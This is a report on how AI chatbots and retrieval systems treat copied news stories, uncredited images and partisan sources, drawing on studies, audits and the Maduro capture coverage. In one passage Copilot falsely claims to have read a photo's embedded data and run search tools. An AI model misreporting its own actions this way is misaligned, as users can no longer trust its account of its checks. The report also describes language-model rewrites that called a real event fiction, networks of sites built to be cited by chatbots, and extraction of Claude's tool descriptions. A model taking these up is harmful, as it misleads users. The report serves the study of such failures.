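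An experiment by Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, seems to contradict these results. They asked four small models 1,900 questions about fictional events and supplied one to five documents with each question, all supporting the right answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 73% correctly with one document and 72% with five copies of it. Five rewrites of the document made no real difference either, but five different documents raised the score to 88%.

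Ross and colleagues tested whether a model could find an answer in documents that were all correct, and a model that overlooks a fact in one document will probably overlook it in an identical copy. Metales and colleagues, by contrast, tested whether the model believed what it found. Together, the studies suggest that copies do little to help a model understand a story but can still make it more confident that the story is true. Copies also take up space that other documents could fill. If a system passes ten documents to its model and eight are the same wire story, it has left out up to seven that might have contained something new.

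All the models in these three studies are small or no longer current, and newer ones may handle copies better.

### Removing copies or explaining them

A system can remove copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles, grouped the articles that seemed to be copies, and showed the model only the earliest from each group. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 9% for ordinary reprints. The 9% makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers had found these reprints with the same software they used to group the copies. For copies that a language model had reworded, the share fell from 67% to 14%, and that result doesn't have this problem.

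The filter also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama 3.2, from 34% to 24%. Repetition had made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept true stories as well as false ones, so it accepted fewer true stories once the copies were removed. Its users would therefore see fewer true reports, though arguably the model should never have accepted those reports on the basis of repetition.

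Reworded copies of an article are hard to detect. Software that compares runs of words linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 rewrites that three language models produced. The researchers therefore added a test based on names, dates, numbers and quotations. A reporter who covers an event independently usually finds a new witness or figure, while a rewrite mostly reuses the original's details. The software treated the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its details were new.

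This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent articles. When phi4 was told to invent a few extra names and quotes, the test caught 74%. It did much worse on ordinary journalism, catching just 17% of articles that people had reworked from the same wire story or press release, because journalists tend to add their own details. This kind of filter wouldn't have helped in Boston either, because the outlets there hadn't copied one another's text.

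The same experiment tested a rule that accepts any claim supported by two separate groups of reports, without using the model's judgement. The rule accepted 99% of the false claims that two outlets had agreed to spread together. It accepted only half of the true claims, because the other half came from a single outlet. It would always reject a real exclusive, such as the Courier's story on its first day.

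Another remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on puzzles with an exact right answer. Each puzzle had a hidden yes-or-no fact and three reports from each of two sources. Any single report was right 65% of the time. The researchers told the models how closely the errors in reports from the same source were linked, from not at all to completely.

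Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start, and all six reports say "yes". If the errors are independent, the probability of "yes" is 98%. A model that counts each source once uses only two of the reports and gives 78%, which is correct if the three reports from each source are copies of each other.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in nearly every puzzle without any instruction. When told to count each source once, they followed the instruction perfectly and became less accurate wherever the reports contained some independent evidence. When the reports' errors were fully independent, the instruction moved the models' answers away from the correct probability by about 21 percentage points (root mean square). When the reports were complete copies, it made no difference because the models were already discounting the copies.

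The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give too much weight to reports that agreed. The instruction made it less accurate when the errors were independent but more accurate when the reports were complete copies. So whether the instruction helps or harms accuracy can depend on both the model and the documents.

A gentler note worked better for the strong models. It said that a copy or rewording adds no information, that different original reports from one source may add some, and that the model should avoid counting too much or too little. It never made any of the four main models noticeably worse, but when the reports were copies, it helped Haiku less than the stricter instruction did.

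News is harder than these puzzles because articles don't come with figures for how closely their errors match. When the researchers replaced the exact figures with a verbal description of the link between reports, Opus 5.5 matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 puzzles and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Both had matched it in all 998 with the figures. Nobody could have calculated the exact answer from the words alone, so this isn't really a failure, but it does mean that a strong model's skill with probabilities is of limited use until a person or program has worked out where each report came from.

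### How a real capture became a test scenario

Some reposts reverse the original story. On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The White House confirmed the operation, according to EBU Spotlight's fact-check *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*. That morning, WIRED asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader, and ChatGPT and others denied that this had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* credits WIRED and quotes its account at length.

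Other sites rewrote the article, apparently with language models. These rewrites are useful only as specimens of what can go wrong:

| Page | What it did to the story |
|---|---|
| msinformationtech's *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* | Called the capture "a hypothetical, fabricated news event" that WIRED had used as a test |
| The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* | Wrote that WIRED had tested chatbots with a "fabricated scenario" |
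| AI Radar's *La disputa sul Venezuela* | Kept the capture as a disputed claim, credited the story to the New York Times, and called ChatGPT "the Meta LLM model" |

ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI, not Meta. The most serious error is in the msinformationtech version, which treats the capture as fictional and therefore describes ChatGPT as "factually correct in its denial". WIRED had reported that the denial was wrong.

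The blog rewrote a second WIRED article, about fake images of the capture, under the title *AI Disinformation Surges After Fictional Maduro Claim* (2026). The rewrite called President Trump's announcement fictional and said the attorney general had "falsely" announced charges against Maduro. It also described 2024 as "a fictional future date", although it was dated January 4, 2026. A person writing that week would be unlikely to make this mistake, but a language model could if its training ended before 2024. The rewriting software probably failed in the same way as the chatbots described in the articles it rewrote.

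A search on Maduro's capture could return these pages together, and three of them, from two different sites, agree that it was fiction. They provide no evidence that it was, because all three derive from WIRED, which reported the capture as real. As with the police officers in the Boston case, the two sites could have made the same error without copying each other, if both used models with the same gap in their knowledge.

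These pages also show that it matters which copy a filter keeps. The rewrites reuse WIRED's names and quotes, so a test based on these details would probably group them with the original, and rightly. But as Metales and colleagues point out, the test can't distinguish a report that repeats another from one that contradicts it. A system that kept the rewrite and discarded WIRED's article would have lost the facts along with the duplicates. Keeping the earliest version, as Metales and colleagues did, is safer than keeping the one that best matches the user's question.

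A few odd pages aren't enough to tell how often this happens. The model could have caught it here by comparing the rewrites with direct coverage of the event. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), which discusses the same WIRED test, describes the capture as a breaking news event.

### When assistants cite the copy

An assistant that reads a faithful copy may still credit the wrong outlet. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test of this by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which a plain Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

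The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity was wrong 37% of the time, and Grok 3 was wrong 94% of the time. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts.

Some tools identified an article correctly but linked to a copy. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions for three of the ten Texas Tribune articles, although Perplexity had a partnership with the Tribune. The free version of Perplexity cited an unofficial copy of another. USA Today had blocked ChatGPT's web crawler, the program that collects pages for it, but ChatGPT still cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article.

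A licensed copy on Yahoo News usually has the same text as the original, so citing it loses little accuracy. But the reader may believe that Yahoo did the reporting, and if the assistant also cites the original, one article can look like two sources. An unofficial copy is riskier because nobody has promised to keep its text accurate or add later corrections.

Few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt, and the companies have since replaced all of these models. In a later test at McGill University that was closer to ordinary use, Bridgman and Owen (2026, *AI News Audit*) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about the subjects of 140 Canadian news articles from February 2026, with web search on. Of the answers, 52% linked to at least one Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. The share that named a source ranged from 2% for Gemini to 54% for ChatGPT.

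When the researchers directly asked for sources, the models named one far more often, from 74% of the time for Grok to 97% for Claude. So the models could name their sources but usually didn't unless asked. The test counted any Canadian outlet, not only the one that broke the story, so it doesn't show how often the models credited the original reporting.

### Finding the first report

To decide whether several pages are one source, a reader or a model has to trace each of them back to its first report, as Ahern and Sosyura did for takeover rumours. These steps help:

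1. Follow the credits. Look for "according to the Courier", a link, an agency's name near the byline, or a note at the end of the article. Repeat this on each page it leads to.
2. If there is no credit, search for something distinctive, such as an exact quotation, an unusual number or a misspelt name. An error that appears on several pages is especially useful, because independent reporters would rarely make the same one.
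3. Compare the publication times, but don't rely on them. Outlets change the time when they update a story, and a newspaper may post an agency's story before the agency's own site does.
4. Check who owns the outlets, and whether the quotes come from a press release.
5. Look for signs of original reporting. "Told the Courier" and "in documents seen by the Courier" show that the newspaper claims to have spoken to somebody or read something itself. "Reportedly" and "sources say" on an aggregator do not.
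6. Stop at the report that explains how it got the information, and compare its wording with the later versions. For Harwick, this is where "if the finance ministry agrees" would reappear.

The earliest page to which a claim can be traced sometimes names no source and doesn't explain how its writer knew. That page may be the original, or its writer may have removed the credit to an earlier one. Either way, the pages that copied it count as one report with no stated basis.

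The original may also be behind a paywall, or its publisher may have blocked the assistant's crawler. Bridgman and Owen found that models covered paywalled articles almost as well as free ones, mostly because another outlet had a free version of the same story. This is fine if the other outlet did its own reporting, but if it only rewrote the paywalled article, the model is relying on a second-hand account. Several rewrites of the same article are still one source. CJR's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* describes a case in which OpenAI's Atlas browser pieced together a summary of a PCMag article from tweets, syndicated versions and other outlets' mentions of it.

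A licensed reprint is the best substitute for the original because it normally has the full text. A careful summary that credits the original and repeats its description of the source is the next best. The headline and opening lines are often free to read and can confirm that the article exists, but they are the parts most likely to omit conditions such as the "if" in the Harwick story. When two rewrites differ, the more cautious one is usually the safer guide to the original, since rewriting tends to remove doubts.

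The model can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the article. The transport ministry may have issued a statement, or a rival newspaper may have found its own source. A good document from the ministry could make the paywalled article unnecessary.

If none of this turns up, the model should name the outlet that did the reporting, link to the page it read, and tell the user that it couldn't open the original. For the commuter, it might write, "The Courier reports that the minister wants to close the line if the finance ministry agrees, citing one unnamed person. I could read only other sites' summaries of its story."

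## What can be concluded from an image with no credit?

Tracing a picture can be harder than tracing a news report, because copying an image often removes the data about where it came from. Take the invented photograph of a flooded street that a news site captions "Lindholm, Sunday", with no credit. Readers could ask three separate questions about it:

| Question | A worrying answer |
|---|---|
| Who made it? | A stranger posted it, and the site never found out who took it. |
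| Did anyone alter or generate it? | Somebody used an AI image generator to raise the water level. |
| Does it show what the caption says? | It is a genuine photograph of a flood in another town in 2021. |

A credit is mainly evidence of who made the picture. It also makes fakery or a wrong caption somewhat less likely, because a named photographer or agency has a reputation to protect. But an unaltered photograph by a known photographer can still have the wrong caption, and a missing credit doesn't mean that the caption is wrong.

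Many misleading pictures are genuine. After the capture of Nicolás Maduro, President Trump shared a video that supposedly showed Venezuelans celebrating. According to a fact-check in Newsday, it showed students in Los Angeles on a traditional run in their underwear. Software that looks for signs of AI would not have caught this error.

### How pictures lose their credits

News pictures come from three main kinds of supplier. The credits below are invented.

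| Kind | Who supplies it | Possible credit | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency picture | A photographer who works for a news agency or sells through one | "Jo Berg/Northern Press" | The agency may have taken the picture from a partner without checking it. |
| Handout | An organisation involved in the event | "Handout/Lindholm fire service" | The organisation chose what to show. |
| Eyewitness picture | A member of the public | "Courtesy of a resident" | The person who posted it may not be the person who took it. |

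The credit can appear in a line under the picture, in metadata embedded in the image file, or in both. The metadata can include the photographer's name, the date, the caption and the copyright owner.

Suppose Jo Berg's picture of Lindholm reaches a newspaper with all of this data. The newspaper's website automatically shrinks the picture for phones, which discards the embedded data. A reader posts a screenshot without the credit line, and an aggregator copies the post. The aggregator's copy has no embedded or visible credit, although nobody tried to hide where the picture came from.

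The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains a widely used standard for embedded photo data, checks each month how much of this data news sites keep. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) compares its results with a 2018 survey by the company IMATAG:

| Images on news sites | 2018 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No embedded data at all | 80% | 89.3% |
| Some data, but no credit or copyright | 12% | 3.0% |
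| Data including a credit or copyright | 8% | 7.7% |

The two surveys sampled images differently, so the change between them is less certain than the overall finding. IPTC examines only the main photograph from each of up to 20 recent articles per site, and it can't always tell whether a publisher removed the data or never had it.

Some of the best-known newspapers don't keep credits embedded in their images. IPTC found none in the pictures it sampled from The New York Times, The Guardian and The Washington Post, but found them in 95% of those from USA Today. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) found no embedded data for 377 of the 477 publishers in its run of November 1, 2026, which covered 7,350 images.

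A lack of embedded data is very weak evidence that a picture is fake. If 89% of genuine news pictures and, in the worst case, 100% of fakes have no embedded data, the likelihood ratio for "genuine" is 0.89, which lowers a 50% chance that the picture is genuine to 47%.

A missing credit line under a picture is more informative on some sites than on others. If a newspaper prints a photographer's name under almost every picture, a reader can reasonably wonder why one picture has none. On an aggregator that never prints credits, the absence means almost nothing.

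### Fakes with a proper credit

A picture with a credit can still be fake. The German magazine Der Spiegel removed several pictures from its coverage of Iran after deciding they were probably AI-generated or manipulated, according to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI*. The pictures came from an agency called SalamPix and reached German picture databases through the French agency Abaca Press. An Iranian photographer admitted supplying SalamPix with images from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards without labelling their source.

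A forensics company examined five of the suspicious pictures for Der Spiegel. It classified three as probably AI-generated, found traces of an AI tool in another, and found nothing wrong with the fifth. The Dutch news agency ANP had already blocked about 1,000 SalamPix pictures. Each credit correctly named the companies that had handled the picture, but none of those companies had caught the problem.

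Something similar seems to have happened with a picture of a bloodied Maduro. Particle's *Photo Agencies Retract AI-Generated Image of Maduro After Forensic Review*, an automated news summary and so a weak source, reports that the picture reached newsrooms with the credit "ddp/WD/Polaris", and that the Berliner Morgenpost published it and later apologised. A fact-check by the Australian news agency AAP described what appears to be the same picture, down to a soldier's missing little finger. Dirga (2026), in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, cited the picture's absence from credible outlets as evidence against it, but if Particle's account is right, at least one newspaper had published it.

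### Looking for an earlier copy

The quickest check is usually a reverse image search, which uses a picture as the query instead of words. Tools such as Google's image search and TinEye turn the picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and look for matches in a database. If a copy of the Lindholm picture appeared online in 2021, the picture can't show last Sunday's flood.

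An earlier version can also show that a picture was altered. Dirga reports that one image of Maduro in handcuffs was originally a photograph of Viktor Medvedchuk, a pro-Russian politician whom Ukrainian forces arrested in 2022. Somebody had replaced Medvedchuk's head with Maduro's, which was much too large for the body.

Newsrooms don't always check whether an image has already been debunked. In March 2026, several Taiwanese news outlets ran an image of Maduro in a prison cell. Fact-checkers had shown two months earlier that it was AI-generated, according to Annie Lab's *Taiwan media share outdated AI-generated ‘Maduro in detention’ image as real* (2026).

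A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. A resident's photograph from this morning has no earlier copies, and neither does an image that somebody generated this morning. Even when a search does find copies, the oldest one in the database may be a repost of an earlier one that the search missed.

### Working out the place and time

The next step is to compare the picture with what is known about the place. Someone checking the Lindholm picture could match the bridge and shopfronts with older photographs of the town, then compare the water level with Sunday's river records. Matching buildings would support the location, but the picture could still show an earlier flood in the same street, unless it includes a shop that opened last month.

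Data embedded in an image file can help establish when a photograph was taken, if the data survives. In 2019, PolitiFact used it to help show that a White House photograph of Trump watching a raid on the leader of Islamic State was taken during the raid. Such data can be wrong, for example if nobody set the camera's clock.

Visible mistakes can also reveal a generated picture. *After Nicolás Maduro's capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* (Tuquero, 2026) reports Venezuelan flags with seven stars instead of eight and illegible protest signs. A picture without such mistakes may still be generated, because image generators keep improving.

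People also see signs of AI in pictures that news organisations stand behind. In March 2026, an account on X claimed that a New York Times photograph of a huge crowd in Tehran showed "digital manipulation", citing features such as a uniform texture across the crowd. TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* reports that the newspaper defended the picture.

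### Signed credentials

Ordinary embedded data is easy to change. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for a more secure version called Content Credentials.

When a camera, editing program or image generator that supports the standard saves a picture, it adds a manifest, a set of statements about the picture's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The device or program then digitally signs the manifest and ties it to the file. If somebody later changes the statements, checking software can detect that the signature no longer matches.

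A valid signature shows who signed the statements, but the statements could still be false. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write that people should trust the content only as far as they trust the signer. A signing camera could also take an authentic photograph of a printed fake. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the standard lets some parts of a file change without detection, and that the standard's designers never meant it to determine authenticity.

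Few news pictures have these credentials. In July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) found them in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. OpenAI, which makes an image generator, had signed six of the 15, more than anyone else. By November the share had risen to 0.54%.

Cameras that attach credentials to images have been on sale since Leica released one in October 2023, but screenshots and most uploads remove the credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A missing credential is therefore not evidence that an image is fake or that it is authentic. *It's make or break time for AI labeling systems* (Weatherbed, 2026) reports that OpenAI's help page used to warn that an image without this data "may or may not have been generated with ChatGPT".

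Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make genuine pictures look synthetic or synthetic ones look genuine. For instance, an attacker could use AI to change one corner of a real photograph so that websites label the whole picture as AI-made. Mislabelling can also happen without an attacker. Weatherbed describes how Instagram put AI labels on pictures that photographers insisted they had taken themselves. Young and colleagues suggest that checking tools show which parts of a picture were edited.

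### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive copying that removes the metadata. Google's SynthID makes tiny changes to an image as Google's AI generates or edits it. People can't see the changes, but a detector can recognise them.

SynthID is far more common in AI images than C2PA is in news photographs. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with it by May 2026. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images the same month, and Google announced that people would be able to check for it in Chrome and Search as well as in the Gemini app.

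A detected watermark is strong evidence that AI software made or changed at least part of the picture. If the detector finds no watermark, the picture may be a genuine photograph, or it may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID. Weatherbed doubts that many of the freely available models behind the worst fakes will adopt SynthID.

Applying heavy filters or photographing the image on a screen can also hide the watermark. EBU Spotlight's *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* (2026) therefore advises people who get an unclear result to look for a cleaner copy and test that.

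### Three pictures of Maduro

For several hours after Trump announced Maduro's capture on January 3, 2026, there was no official picture. Ian Weber, an AI video enthusiast in Spain with fewer than 100 followers on X, used a Google image generator to fake one. His translated prompt, according to an AFP interview in The Star's *'Never expected this'* (2026), was "Nicolas Maduro detained by American assault forces. Put granular photo." He cropped out the visible Gemini mark and posted the image within 20 minutes of the announcement.

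The picture spread to millions of people. Some asked Grok whether it was real, and Grok sometimes said it was. Two days later Weber wrote under his post that he had made the image with AI, but almost nobody noticed.

Cropping the picture had not removed SynthID, the invisible watermark. Tuquero found uncropped copies, and Gemini detected the watermark in them. EBU Spotlight started with a version that was harder to check and looked like a photograph of a television screen. It then found a clearer copy, and the detector recognised the watermark in a few small areas.

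This settled who made the picture and how, but it was no evidence about whether US forces had captured Maduro, which they had. A chatbot that inferred from Weber's fake image that the capture didn't happen would have been wrong.

Later that day, Trump posted a picture of a blindfolded man in a grey tracksuit and wrote that it showed Maduro on board the USS Iwo Jima, an American warship. His caption named no photographer. Meaghan Looram, director of photography at The New York Times, explained in a column how the newspaper had assessed this picture and two others. CounterPunch's *On Seeing the Photo of Nicolás Maduro Aboard the U.S.S. Iwo Jima* (2026), an opinion piece by the art historian Stephen Eisenman, summarises her account:

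| Picture | What made the editors cautious | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Maduro in handcuffs inside an aircraft | Two rows of windows, unlike any aircraft they could identify | Not to run it |
| Maduro between two drug enforcement agents, probably Weber's image | Different clothes from those in the aircraft picture | Not to run it |
| Trump's picture | Poor quality, perhaps copied from a printout or screen, and obvious cropping | To publish it |

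The editors used an AI detector and their own judgement but couldn't confirm that Trump's picture was genuine. Trusting News' *As AI images flood the internet* quotes Looram as writing that "there is no tool that unequivocally verifies images". The editors published the picture because the president's endorsement of it was news even if it was fake.

This reasoning depends on the wording. "Trump posted a picture that he said shows Maduro on a US warship" would be true whether or not the picture was authentic. The bare caption "Maduro on a US warship" would have made the Times responsible for a claim it couldn't check. Eisenman considers the decision reasonable, and writes that the picture is by all accounts authentic and that a slightly larger version has since appeared.

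Trump was also in a good position to have a real photograph, because his forces were holding Maduro. He had no such access to street parties in Venezuela, and the video he shared as showing one was actually of students in Los Angeles.

The aircraft picture was harder to resolve. Malashenko (2026), in *This 'Official Photo' Of Maduro In U.S. Custody Can NOT Be Traced*, found no sign that it came from the US government and noted that the windows didn't match any vessel or aircraft used to move Maduro. The fact-checking site Lead Stories rated it "Unverified", which is more careful than "fake" when a picture looks wrong but its maker is unknown.

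### Chatbots as photo checkers

In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists. It asked whether each picture was real, where and when it was taken, and who it came from. Only 14 of the 280 answers got the location, date and photographer right, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). GPT-5, the best performer, got all three right for just over a quarter of the pictures.

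Most of the chatbots generated a description of the picture and searched for that text instead of running a reverse image search. The same description could fit many other pictures. One version of ChatGPT identified a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco as one damaged by shelling in Ukraine, because both photographs showed a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling.

Visual clues helped some chatbots but misled others. Perplexity used a Spanish number plate, the buildings and the muddy brown water to correctly trace a flood photograph to Valencia. Grok identified many of the same clues but placed the flood in Venice, Italy, because of a T-shirt with the words "Venice Beach". In August 2025, outside this test, Grok misidentified an AFP photograph of a malnourished girl in Gaza as one from Yemen in 2018.

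Every chatbot in the Tow Center's test called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and one ChatGPT model did this for six of the ten. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza partly because it hadn't found the picture in any reputable outlet or agency, although the press had published it. GPT-5's argument was that such a striking scene would have appeared in the press if it were real.

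Copilot's answer about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar falsely described reading the file's embedded data, which didn't exist, and using several search tools. It credited the picture to "John Smith" and gave the location as Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

Chatbots also mistake fake images for real ones. RNZ (2025) carried an AFP report that Gemini and Copilot had both called a picture of a protest genuine, although Google's Gemini had generated it. A chatbot's answer should make clear whether it judged the picture by how it looks, which is a guess, or ran a SynthID check, which tests for a watermark in the image.

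Full Fact's 2026 trial provides some evidence. The charity asked chatbots questions before and after publishing its fact-checks. Before publication, ChatGPT misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as showing a named street in Tel Aviv on an exact date in 2024. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair window as real changed its answer once the fact-check was online, but two Gemini models still accepted a fake picture of Earth supposedly taken on the Artemis II Moon mission.

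These corrections suggest that the models often relied on finding existing fact-checks, which doesn't help in the first hours after an event. The companies have since released newer models, which may be better at running image searches and watermark checks themselves.

### What to say about an untraced picture

An answer about a picture it can't trace should deal separately with who made it, whether anyone altered or generated it, and whether the caption is right. It should also report which checks the model ran and what they found. For the Lindholm picture, a good answer might read:

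"The site doesn't credit this picture, and I couldn't find out who took it. The earliest copy I found is from Sunday afternoon. The bridge matches photographs of Lindholm, but I can't tell whether the picture shows this flood or an earlier one. I found no AI watermark, but the picture could still be AI-generated. The river authority also reports flooding in Lindholm on Sunday."

The river authority's report matters most if the user wants to know about the flood rather than the photograph. With that report, the model can state that Lindholm flooded without using the picture as evidence. If the model doesn't have the report, it should say only that the site published a picture that it says shows flooding in Lindholm.

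"I couldn't verify this picture" is accurate, but many readers will take it to mean the picture is probably fake. Young and colleagues have the same worry about credentials, and call for research and education to stop people discrediting genuine pictures that lack them. The model could add that most pictures on news sites have no embedded data. It should call a picture fake only if it has found positive evidence, such as a watermark, an older original or the person who made it.

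A missing photo credit also shouldn't lower the model's confidence in the accompanying article. The reporter may have interviewed six residents and named them all, while someone else at the newspaper chose the photograph.

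## How do current systems choose and rank news sources?

A chatbot can weigh only the pages its search system returns. If a search about the Harwick railway line finds the aggregator's "Harwick line to close in March" but not the Courier's original story, the model never receives the condition "if the finance ministry agrees". AI companies publish little about how their systems choose between such pages. Researchers have published several methods, but most score the website or the type of source and don't account for how the writer of a particular claim got the information.

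### From the search index to the answer

The quality of a source can affect an answer in five places:

| Where | What it affects | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The search index | Which pages a search can find at all | Whether a site asks crawlers to stay away, but not which pages a company has indexed |
| Ranking | Which of those pages reach the model | General statements, but not the formula |
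| Ratings of websites | Which sites a system excludes, or what label readers see | NewsGuard's criteria, and its scores for subscribers |
| Written instructions | How the model should treat what it reads | OpenAI's Model Spec and some of Anthropic's prompts |
| The model's own tendencies | Which page it follows when two disagree | Test results for models that anyone can download |

Publishers have some control over what gets indexed. Newspapers that sell subscriptions have a reason to block AI crawlers, as USA Today did with ChatGPT's, while sites that exist to spread a message benefit from letting them in. An index can therefore end up with many promotional pages and too few stories by paid reporters. Some AI companies license publishers' articles, but Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* found that these deals didn't guarantee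 accurate citations.

Google builds its AI features on its ordinary search ranking systems. Its spokesperson Davis Thompson described those systems as "designed to show high quality content and block spam and abuse", according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). That description doesn't include how much weight a site's reliability gets, or whether an original report ranks above its copies.

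Companies also give a model written instructions, called a system prompt, at the start of each conversation. These could include a rule such as "name the outlet that did the reporting". Anthropic publishes one system prompt for each of its current Claude models, but Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that these apply to some chats with web search turned off. The company doesn't publish the prompts for chats with search turned on, which matter most for news. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the published prompts also omit the descriptions of the model's tools, which he obtained by asking Claude to list its tools and copy out the descriptions.

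OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) says it covers default behaviour on honesty and factuality, among much else. OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. An honest model shouldn't present a rumour as a fact, but honesty alone doesn't settle how far to believe an unnamed official. The model also can't make up for a search that returned the wrong pages.

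### Campaign sites that look like local newspapers

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard tested how often chatbots cited partisan sites that resemble local newspapers. It gave seven chatbots election prompts involving 12 such sites, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, and published the results in Politico. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites.

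| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, which would mean that ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 17 answers and Grok in seven. With so few answers, small differences between the chatbots could be due to chance. The lack of warnings is harder to attribute to chance, since only one of the 168 answers included a warning that a cited site was partisan. In about 13 answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

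Readers could learn little from the sites' names about who ran them. The Alaska Independent belongs to a group called American Independent Media, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet, reported who was behind both sites and said it had no connection with The Alaska Independent.

NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites, so it benefits if people think chatbots need them. Its prompts also involved particular sites, and chatbots may cite such sites less often when answering ordinary election questions. The audit counted citations, not false statements, and a partisan site can publish accurate stories.

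NPR ran a similar test on October 22 and 23, with 37 questions about candidates. In 19 of its answers, ChatGPT cited a network of sites that mostly promoted Democrats. When NPR asked which House candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan". It linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which described itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. All 16 of the Beacon's stories were about McCann.

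NPR couldn't find out who ran the network. The security firm VisionHeight identified 37 related sites, all set up on September 15 and all but one registered within eight minutes. The Beacon was therefore about five weeks old when ChatGPT cited it. Bot Mutiny reports that the sites explicitly allowed a long list of AI crawlers, published many articles as questions and answers, and provided plain-text lists of their articles. The Beacon's code also labelled its pages as news articles.

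A search system that ranks pages by relevance will favour a page like this because it answers the question a voter is likely to ask. The problem is probably worse for obscure candidates, who have little other coverage. For five Michigan city council candidates, ChatGPT cited the Wolverine State Report, a site in the network, every time.

Gemini cited none of these sites, although it declined to answer seven of the questions. The sites were also missing from Google's first page of results, where VisionHeight had found at least one in early October, ranked above the election reference site Ballotpedia. Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation and acted. Gemini may therefore not have cited the network because Google had already removed or demoted it in search, rather than because the model classified the sites as partisan.

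OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's search tools "cite from a range of sources so people can explore", and that the company acts on problems people report. NPR then asked one of its questions five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time. NPR had asked each original question only once, so repeating the whole test could produce a different total.

A chatbot may cite a propaganda site to debunk its claims rather than repeat them. In the earlier test of foreign propaganda by NPR and NewsGuard, Huo found that AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them, yet chatbots failed the test less often. ChatGPT, though, supported a comparison between candidates by citing a site that covered only McCann.

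### Multiplying relevance by reliability

A system can make unreliable sites less prominent by giving each type of source a score in advance. Such a score is a source prior, because the system assigns it before anybody reads the particular claim. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this formula:

score = similarity × λ(source)

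Similarity measures how closely the meaning of a page matches the question, and λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the prior for that type of source. They chose the values of λ by hand for medical documents:

| Type of source | λ |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User's post | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
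| AI-generated | 0.30 |

The system first finds the 15 most similar documents, multiplies each document's similarity by its λ, and keeps the five with the highest scores. Applied to the Harwick line, with invented similarities, the formula might give:

| Page | Similarity | λ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry page about timetables on the line | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| The Courier's original story | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
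| Local blog about the line | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Aggregator's rewrite, from an unknown source | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Ranking by similarity alone would have reversed this order and put the misleading rewrite first. The formula correctly moves the Courier above the rewrite, but it also ranks a page about timetables above the only story based on an account from someone who was in the meeting.

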